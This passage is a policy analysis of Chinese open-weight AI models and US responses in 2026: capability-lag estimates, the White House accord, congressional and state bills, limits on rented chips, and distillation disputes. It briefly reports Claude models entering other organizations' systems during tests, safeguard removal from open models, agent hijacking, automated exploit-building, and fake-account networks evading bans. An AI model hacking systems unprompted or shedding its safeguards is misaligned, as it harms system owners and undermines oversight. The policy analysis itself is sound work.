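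These improvements mostly help people who use the models as their developers intended. A business whose agent reads email benefits when the agent is harder to hijack. But an attacker with $4,400 can still remove GLM's refusals, however good Z.ai makes them. The gap between Chinese and American models is therefore narrowing for honest users, but open models remain easier to misuse than closed ones. Only filtering like Moonshot's addresses this misuse, and so far it has removed a small part of the relevant ability.

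### How far behind are they?

Estimates of the capability lag range from two to ten months, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates from one research group. Figures from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, summarized in Japanese by Head Topics, measure the days between the release of an open model's weights and the first public release of a closed model that scored at least as well. *How far behind are open models* separates public benchmarks from private ones, which developers can't train on.

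| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release | 64 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
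| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Raschka's estimate of the lag is the shortest partly because he measures on the day of release, when an open model ranks highest. Kimi K3, for example, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September. He also counts only closed models that the public could use, which excludes Mythos Preview. The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open models score higher on public benchmarks partly because their developers prepared them for those tests.

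The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, one executive said that "soon there won't be a gap at all". UK AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI describes the May gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

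Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If open models are 4.4 months behind, they trail by 4.4 ÷ 3.9, or about 1.13 doublings. They gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 doublings a month, so they would catch up in roughly 15 months, but only if both growth rates stay constant.

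In a later essay, Qian argues that Americans keep treating China as about to win even though evaluations consistently put its models months behind. Qian also argues that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. The answer depends on what the lead is for, since a few months might matter little to a company choosing a chatbot but a great deal to one patching its servers.

Most of these estimates also assume that users reach the models through well-equipped hosts. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. An attacker who runs a model only on their own modest hardware is further behind than the table shows, though many will rent better hardware.

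### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public, on 7 April 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to the House chairmen, an American frontier developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Their foreword names neither the developer nor a particular test, so the comparison is about the kind of task the models can do, not their scores. By these dates, the ability went from a restricted American model to a free download in four to five months.

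That is probably the short end of the range. Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months before August, and those models are older than Mythos Preview.

Suppose the government withholds an American model from the public, and an equivalent Chinese model becomes available to download after four and a half months. An attacker willing to use either model waits only until the first one is available. A 30-day review delays that attacker by at most a month. A five-month ban delays the attacker by four and a half months, as does a permanent ban. After that, the restriction affects only people who can't or won't use the Chinese model, many of them defenders whose lawyers are cautious about it.

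Even these figures are upper limits, because they are based on the assumption that the American model would otherwise have been released without working safeguards. Fable 5 had strong filters, so attackers would not have had its full ability even if it had been released.

A restriction can also change the lag. If Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs, keeping a model private gives them less to copy and may slow them down. Only about 50 companies had Mythos Preview at first, which would have made it hard to distil. But delaying an American release shortens the lead of publicly available American models even if Chinese developers make no extra progress, and a long enough delay would give the public the Chinese model first. Measured from 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to general customers, GLM-5.3 was only two to three months behind.

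The value of a four-month delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could read the fixes and work backwards to the flaws. Four months is ample time to update a browser, but many hospitals run equipment that nobody has patched for years, and for them the delay would mostly postpone the attack.

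## September to December 2026: the White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump dismissed the idea two days later. By the end of the month he had signed an accord that left the companies to regulate themselves, while members of Congress from both parties were proposing binding rules.

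Whether a measure applies to foreign models depends largely on which companies it covers. A rule for companies based in the United States would not cover Moonshot. A rule for any company that offers its model to Americans would nominally cover it. A rule for anyone who makes a model available in the United States, whoever built it, could also cover the American hosts that serve Kimi K3.

### The accord

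The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has six corporate signatories, all American: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the accord is not only about machines that surpass people. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

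1. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for risks in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

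The promise about hacking followed several accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. That part of the accord is therefore mostly about models that attack systems without being told to. With Chinese models, officials usually worry instead that a criminal will ask for an exploit and the model will provide it.

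No government body can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text leaves open writing the measures into law later. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers, might still take action against a signatory that ignored its promises, but it could not do so on that basis against a company that never signed.

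CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials announced when they met the signatories on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single way of testing. OpenAI and Meta could therefore hire different firms that test different things, and a hospital choosing between their models could not compare the results.

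The accord does not directly cover models whose developers have not signed it, and no Chinese developer has. It also does little to restrict American companies that handle such models. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Anysphere, which built Composer 2 on Kimi, did not sign either. Each signatory promised to monitor only "its models", meaning the company's own. If Google rents out a Chinese open-weight model on its cloud, it can fairly argue that the promise doesn't cover that model.

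The accord partly fills a gap in US oversight. The federal review framework exempts open-weight models, but the accord does not. Nvidia and Meta, which both publish weights, signed it and so promised to watch for dangerous abilities during training, when they can still do something about them.

### The bills, by what decides coverage

| Bill | What decides coverage | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | For government testing, location in the United States or a foreign adversary | House committee approved it 29–0 |
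| Great American AI Act, now partly the FRONTIER Act | Business in American commerce, plus computing used in training | Safety bill introduced in July; sent to House Energy and Commerce |
| American AI Security Act | Release or deployment of a model that Commerce Department rules would cover | Introduced in November; sent to two House committees |
| No Adversarial AI Act | A foreign adversary's influence over the AI | Introduced in June 2025 |
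| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying a superintelligent system | Announced in September |

None of them had become law by early December.

The AI Security and Innovation Act got the most support in committee, probably because it requires the least. It would put CAISI into law under a slightly different name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with four co-sponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously. The version before the committee's changes, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have the center evaluate frontier systems from developers located in the United States or in "a foreign adversary", which under defence law means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The director could add any other relevant system, such as a French model or an American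 derivative of a Chinese one.

Location therefore determines whom the government tests, but the testing places no obligations on anyone. The center would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and developers' cooperation would be voluntary. If a developer did share information, the center could not publish it without the developer's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. Z.ai shares nothing, so it gets neither protection, and CAISI can still download its weights, test the model and publish the results.

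The bill would authorize $20 million a year, compared with the roughly $15 million CAISI had for 2026. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The committee adopted a substitute text and several amendments, as House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records, so the final wording may differ.

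### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees. The two legislators split it up, and the safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, so a developer can qualify wherever it is based. If Moonshot sells access to Americans, it is operating in foreign commerce, and its licence agreements with American hosts would probably count too. A developer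 that posts free weights from Beijing and signs no licence agreements has a better argument that it is not operating in foreign commerce.

The duties grow with the company, measured over three years and counting its affiliates.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
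| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual outside audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed outside organization |

These thresholds could miss some of the Chinese models that worry officials most. Researchers often estimate training computation by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. Kimi K3 is much bigger and might exceed it.

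The Commerce official in charge could raise the computing threshold, but only Congress could lower it. Dangerous models could therefore fall below the threshold as developers learn to get more ability out of less computing. The $1 billion spending test could also miss companies that copy other models cheaply or train efficiently. DeepSeek could then be a frontier developer without having to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

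The bill does not exempt open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, which covers posting weights on Hugging Face. A developer that first sold a closed model and later released its weights might owe a new report, because the bill lists releasing weights as a possible "substantial modification". But the report can come out at the same time as the weights, so the bill would not give the government time to examine an open model before release.

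The bill imposes duties only on whoever trained a model, so it leaves out companies that host models trained by others. Fireworks, which served Kimi to Cursor, made the model available to a third party in the sense the bill describes, but it has no duties under the bill.

For a derivative model, the bill counts the computing used for both the original training run and any further training. If the base model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a startup's derivative would be over the threshold after its first hour of extra training. The startup could then have to publish a report about a model whose early training it knows little about. The rule might annoy many small American companies, but it is also one of the few ways the bill could produce safety information about a Chinese base model without the Chinese developer's help.

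Under the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, an American developer probably couldn't defend itself by showing that a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 already offers the same help with weapons. The definition counts such help only if it is "not publicly available", but the bill's specific exclusion for public information applies only when a similar version exists outside a foundation model. This affects another recurring argument, that there is no point in restricting an American model if a Chinese one will do the same thing.

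According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's work on a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received its export letter in June. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

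That section would be "the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on grounds of imminent catastrophe. The sponsors presumably want to prevent another improvised shutdown. But the summary describes orders against developers and does not mention hosts. If the final law also leaves out hosts, the Commerce Department might be unable to use its ICTS powers to stop American hosts from serving a Chinese model that seemed about to cause a disaster. It would have to give some other reason, such as espionage. I doubt the sponsors intend this, and a short amendment could fix it.

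Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used different wording in a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, which provides that "No person may deploy an advanced artificial intelligence system" in American commerce without complying with an Energy Department testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that an open-source release counts as deployment. On its face, "no person" could include a host. But the programme can require details of how the developer trained the model, and a host of Kimi K3 has only the weights. A court could decide that the host is breaking the law by serving the model, or that it has nothing to comply with because the testing duties belong to developers. A bill meant to reach hosts would have to list duties that a host can perform, such as testing the model and adding filters.

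### Mandatory review, purchasing bans and a ban on superintelligence

The American AI Security Act would make the federal review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to let the NSA examine a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the existing voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking.

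The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The full 60 days would use up about a third of a six-month capability lag, which is a significant delay, though the developer would know about it in advance.

The duty applies to releasing or deploying a model, so the bill could in principle cover Moonshot. Much would depend on how the Commerce Department writes the regulations on covered models. Moonshot is very unlikely to submit an unreleased model for review, so the regulations would need to specify what Americans may do with a model that skipped it. Otherwise, only American developers would bear the burden in practice.

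Gottheimer introduced a separate bill on Chinese models, the China FIREWALL Act, on 1 October with the Republican Nick LaLota. MeriTalk describes it as barring Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and blocking agencies from buying software that relies on them. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a ban on Chinese-developed AI in general. A ban that covered only open weights would miss the Chinese apps that send users' data to China. Under either version, agencies could not buy products that Americans build on Chinese models, but a private bank still could.

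The No Adversarial AI Act, proposed in June 2025 by sponsors including Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi and Senator Rick Scott, takes a similar approach. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would require the government to publish a list of AI systems "shaped by foreign adversaries" and bar federal agencies from adopting them, except for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A company could get off the list by showing that it was no longer under the adversary's influence.

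This bill covers models based on foreign influence, regardless of their ability or safety, so the list could include a weak Chinese translation model and omit a dangerous American one. Open weights would not obviously exempt a model, since downloading it doesn't change who shaped it. A host could keep serving a listed model to private customers but would lose federal customers. A company could get off the list by changing owners, but it is less clear how model weights could. If an American firm retrains DeepSeek's model, as Perplexity did to make R1 1776, officials would have to decide how much retraining removes the Chinese influence, and nobody has a good test for that.

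Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, which a summary quoted by WLRN defines as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development.

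The ban applies to training and deploying such a system, and it makes no obvious distinction between open and closed models. The United States could stop OpenAI from training one in Texas but could not stop Alibaba from training one in Hangzhou, so it would have to rely on the ban on deployment against a Chinese developer. If that developer published the weights, deployment would be complete before anyone could enforce the law.

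The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, also would not work for models with published weights. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down, for example by cutting off users. Moonshot can shut down its own servers, but not a copy of its model that someone else is running in Chicago.

### An industry regulator

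Treasury Secretary Bessent and Hassabis have each proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA gets its money from its members, writes detailed rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

FINRA has power because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join it. The law can also apply to foreign brokers if they solicit American customers. An AI body with compulsory membership could work the same way, and Moonshot would have to join before it sold access to Americans. Without a law requiring membership, joining the body would be voluntary, as it is with the accord, though unlike the accord the body would have inspectors.

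The comparison with FINRA fails for downloaded models, because investors trade through brokers, while a programmer who downloads K3 may deal only with Hugging Face. To influence open-weight models, the new body would have to admit hosts and model-sharing sites as members. It would also depend financially on the companies it inspected. FINRA has thousands of members, but a handful of frontier developers could easily dominate the new body.

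### California and New York

California and New York have passed their own AI laws ahead of Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

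Neither California's law nor New York's requires the developer to be American. California's defines a developer by what it has trained, and New York's applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so the laws could cover its Qwen models if training any of them took enough computing power. Smaller companies such as Moonshot might escape the main duties. Both laws hold the developer responsible, so they do little about a host that only serves someone else's model.

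California's attorney general would first have to show that a California court has jurisdiction over a Chinese developer. A state court can generally hear a case against an outside company only if the company has aimed its business at that state. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that a man injured in New Jersey could not sue a British machine maker there, even though the company had sold its machines in the United States through an American distributor. A Chinese developer that sells subscriptions to Californians would be easier to sue in California than the British company was in New Jersey, but one that posts model weights for anyone in the world to download has a fairly good argument that the court lacks jurisdiction.

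A federal law would have an advantage over state laws in cases against foreign developers. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the Palestine Liberation Organization, that the Constitution does not place the same limits on federal courts' jurisdiction over foreign defendants as it does on state courts'. Congress could therefore probably allow federal courts to hear cases against a Chinese developer based on its dealings with the United States as a whole.

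Collecting a fine would be harder still, because a Chinese court is very unlikely to enforce one imposed by California. The state would need to find money that the developer holds or is owed in the United States. It may find some in licence fees. If a large host owed such fees to Moonshot, a court could order the host to pay the state instead. DeepSeek charges no such fees for R1. The laws could therefore affect Chinese developers that charge American companies more than those that give their models away.

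There is little sign so far that SB 53 has changed what Chinese developers publish, since safety results from them were still rare in September. Some may fall below the law's thresholds.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Trump wants fewer state AI laws, and his Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose rules conflict with federal aims, according to Mills. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so the government has to win in court or get Congress to act. The order exempts what states buy for their own use, which should protect measures such as Texas's ban on DeepSeek on state devices.

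The Great American AI Act would have gone further, blocking state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leaving states free to regulate how people use AI (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has a narrower provision on catastrophic risk, which would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier developers. Trahan's office says the provision is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law.

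For American developers, the federal law would mostly replace familiar state duties with similar ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft closely tracked the three state laws. The change could matter more for Chinese developers, because federal courts could reach them more easily and state attorneys general could still bring cases under the federal law. But a developer with high revenue and low AI spending could have fewer duties than before, because California's law, unlike the federal draft, has no spending test. If Congress displaced the state laws before setting federal rules, even the weak legal hold that now exists over foreign developers would disappear.

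Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Democrats will then hold both chambers, by 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Democrat Frank Pallone will probably replace Brett Guthrie as chair of the committee that holds the FRONTIER Act.

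The change should help Gottheimer's mandatory review and make it harder to displace state laws without replacing them with strong federal rules. But it won't let Democrats impose rules that Trump opposes. They are short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and neither majority is close to the two-thirds required to override a veto.

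## November 2026: disclosure, computing limits and talks with China

In November, while the bills were in committee, the Trump administration worked on measures that don't depend on testing models. It considered requiring American companies to publicly disclose any use of Chinese models, and it limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. On 19 November, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, two months after the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI.

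### Naming the companies that use Chinese models

On 18 November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use a Chinese model (published in The Straits Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

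The three people who described the plan said it was meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb could keep its Qwen assistant, but guests, investors and members of Congress would be able to read about it. The risk of embarrassment would put much more pressure on famous brands than on a freight company that few consumers have heard of. Disclosure might also embarrass the government, since Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

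A better argument for disclosure is that customers can't allow for a risk they don't know about. In August, Fedasiuk (2026) proposed in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the Federal Trade Commission require AI services to carry a "nutrition label" disclosing which base model they use and where they process users' data. Disclosure would also help enforce purchasing bans, because an agency can't easily keep DeepSeek out of its software if suppliers don't say what their products contain. The House chairmen want an AI bill of materials for much the same reason. Fedasiuk admits that startups with little money will keep choosing the cheapest model regardless of the label.

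Unlike a nutrition label, which lists contents such as salt and sugar, the label in the plan that Reuters described would give only the model's origin. An agent built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 was easy to hijack in CAISI's tests, while public attacks never hijacked one built on GLM-5.2, but both would get the same label. A company that runs Qwen on its own American servers would also get the same label as one that sends its customers' messages to China. A company that used an American open-weight model with its safeguards removed wouldn't need a label.

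A more useful notice would give the exact model version and where it runs, and link to any government test results. Many notices would have no results to link to, since CAISI has published evaluations of only a few Chinese models. Airbnb customizes its Qwen models, so even a good test of the original might not apply to the assistant that guests use.

The plan might also face a legal challenge. Neither the Treasury nor the science office has an obvious power to make a private company post notices about its software. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government couldn't force companies to state on their websites that their products had not been found "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that might have funded armed groups in and around Congo. The court thought the phrase forced companies to confess to a moral failing. A notice saying "Our assistant uses Qwen,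 a model made by Alibaba" would be much easier to defend because it is a statement of fact, though the government's case would be weaker if officials had described the purpose as shaming.

### Limits on rented computing

American export rules restrict sales of the best AI chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. On 15 November the Commerce Department released a rule meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the department to issue it, an unusual arrangement. Bessent had said publicly that the Treasury and Lutnick differed over chips.

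The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to a Chinese company. Because the rule controls the chips, the department doesn't have to argue that using a distant computer is itself an export. That argument was the weak point of its June directive against Anthropic.

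"Large" means more than 12 million units of **total processing performance**, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

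At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. Training DeepSeek V3, the base of R1, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a Chinese lab could stay under the threshold and train a model of that size in about four months. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the figure used in the FRONTIER Act, would take more than ten years. The rule should therefore be a serious obstacle to training very large new models on rented chips, but a much smaller one to improving existing models. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation scores through further training alone, though outsiders don't know how much computing that took.

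Computing counts towards the threshold whether it comes from one data centre or from several linked ones that share work. A lab that rented 700 chips from each of three unconnected companies might stay under the threshold at each, but it would struggle to use the chips together for one large training run.

The rule covers any company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It therefore covers Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, but not a Singaporean company with Chinese founders and no parent elsewhere. This test is easier to apply than the June directive's test of each user's nationality, but a company might escape it by moving its headquarters.

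The rule also covers indirect access through a middleman. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign (National Law Review, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if their owner later rents them to a Chinese company. It excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next video in an app, but companies must file with the department to use this exclusion.

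Data centres that were already renting this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January, so the department could still change the threshold before the 90 days end. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think chips are more likely to be diverted. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

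The rule has obvious gaps. It applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands or uses abroad, so it doesn't clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. It also won't expose smuggled chips if a data centre's operator hides them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that a senior American official said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. Chinese labs have also physically carried training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. The rule should make that harder if the data centres there check who their customers are.

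None of this affects weights that are already public. An American host can keep serving Kimi K3, because the host and its customers aren't Chinese companies. The rule might encourage Chinese developers to publish more weights. If Moonshot can't rent enough chips outside China to serve foreign customers itself, it can publish the model and let American hosts serve it for a fee.

The same document formally repealed the Biden administration's export control on closed model weights, which the Trump administration had said in 2025 it would not enforce. This was the department's only specific control on exporting finished models, and the department removed it while tightening its control over the computing needed to make them.

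### The dispute over distillation

Limits on computing matter less if a developer can get some of the same benefit by copying. In 2026, American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Just Security describes the February accusations, and Fedasiuk describes most of the later ones.

| When | Who made the accusation | Against whom | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
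| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Employees wrote code to get around access limits and collect outputs |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 3.4 million of them traced to Moonshot |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba's Qwen lab | The largest known distillation attack on Anthropic |
| July | White House science adviser Michael Kratsios | Moonshot | A sophisticated platform for copying Fable without detection |
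| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six Chinese developers | Distillation of American models |

Anthropic says the labs bought access through commercial proxy services that ran networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with unrelated traffic to hide the pattern. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it within hours. Moonshot concentrated on how Claude reasons through tasks and uses tools, while DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers during training.

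The exchanges contain little text compared with the data used to train a modern model. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to about 7 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly 2,000 times as many. Copying on this scale can't have given a model most of its general knowledge, but it could have helped a good deal near the end of training, when developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach a model to carry out tasks.

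Fable 5's short time on the market gives some support to Moonshot's denial that it distilled K3. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's outputs in the last weeks of training, but it couldn't have built K3 around them. This doubt applies only to Kratsios's accusation. Anthropic traced its 3.4 million exchanges months before Fable came out, so they involved earlier Claude models. Fedasiuk also notes that hobbyists on Discord, a chat service, got into Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. Moonshot might have had early access too, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

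Bessent offered a different kind of evidence in July, when he said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that another model can pick up if it is trained on that output. The public web contains a lot of text that people generated with American models, so watermarks in a Chinese model don't by themselves prove that its developer used fake accounts.

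Most of the public evidence comes from the accusers' own records. Fedasiuk wants sanctions but argues that CAISI or another independent body should first learn to verify an attack, because punishing a foreign company on a competitor's word is unfair. Three government agencies backed the accusation in the September advisory, but the dispute continued.

People who accept that distillation happened disagree about how much it explains. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning that DeepSeek developed itself, and expects that stopping the copying would slow Chinese labs but not stop them. Just Security is more worried, partly because research suggests that a distilled model can keep the original's abilities while losing some of its safeguards. That might help explain why K3's refusals didn't prevent offensive cyber work in government tests, though Moonshot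 may simply have put little effort into refusals.

### What sanctions would punish

Fedasiuk would sanction labs for fraud, such as setting up fake accounts and evading bans, but not for distillation from openly available outputs, because every AI developer uses distillation, often on its own models. The distinction is sensible because it's much easier to define a fake account than to say how much one model may learn from another. It also avoids the claim that outputs are stolen "intellectual property", which is weak because American copyright law requires a human author.

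Critics reply that American companies are in no position to complain, since Anthropic trained on pirated books. Fedasiuk answers that Anthropic was sued in an American court and paid $1.5 billion to settle, while no court is likely to make Moonshot pay anything. This is a real difference in accountability, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot did what Anthropic says.

Just Security proposes increasing the pressure in stages. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then create a sanctions programme that could bar American cloud companies from supplying these labs with computing for training. It would block nearly all dealings with the labs only if they carried on. Gradual steps would give the labs a reason to stop and lower the risk that Beijing retaliates by restricting exports of critical minerals, which American manufacturers can't easily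 replace.

Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July, but the government had not imposed any on these labs for distillation by the time Reuters reported the disclosure plan in November. The US-China trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January, which gives both sides a reason to wait. Fedasiuk accepts that published weights "cannot be unreleased" and sees sanctions as a way to discourage the next campaign. He also thinks American labs should protect themselves better by checking who their customers are.

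### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both sides would use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More importantly, neither government said what would count as an incident (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

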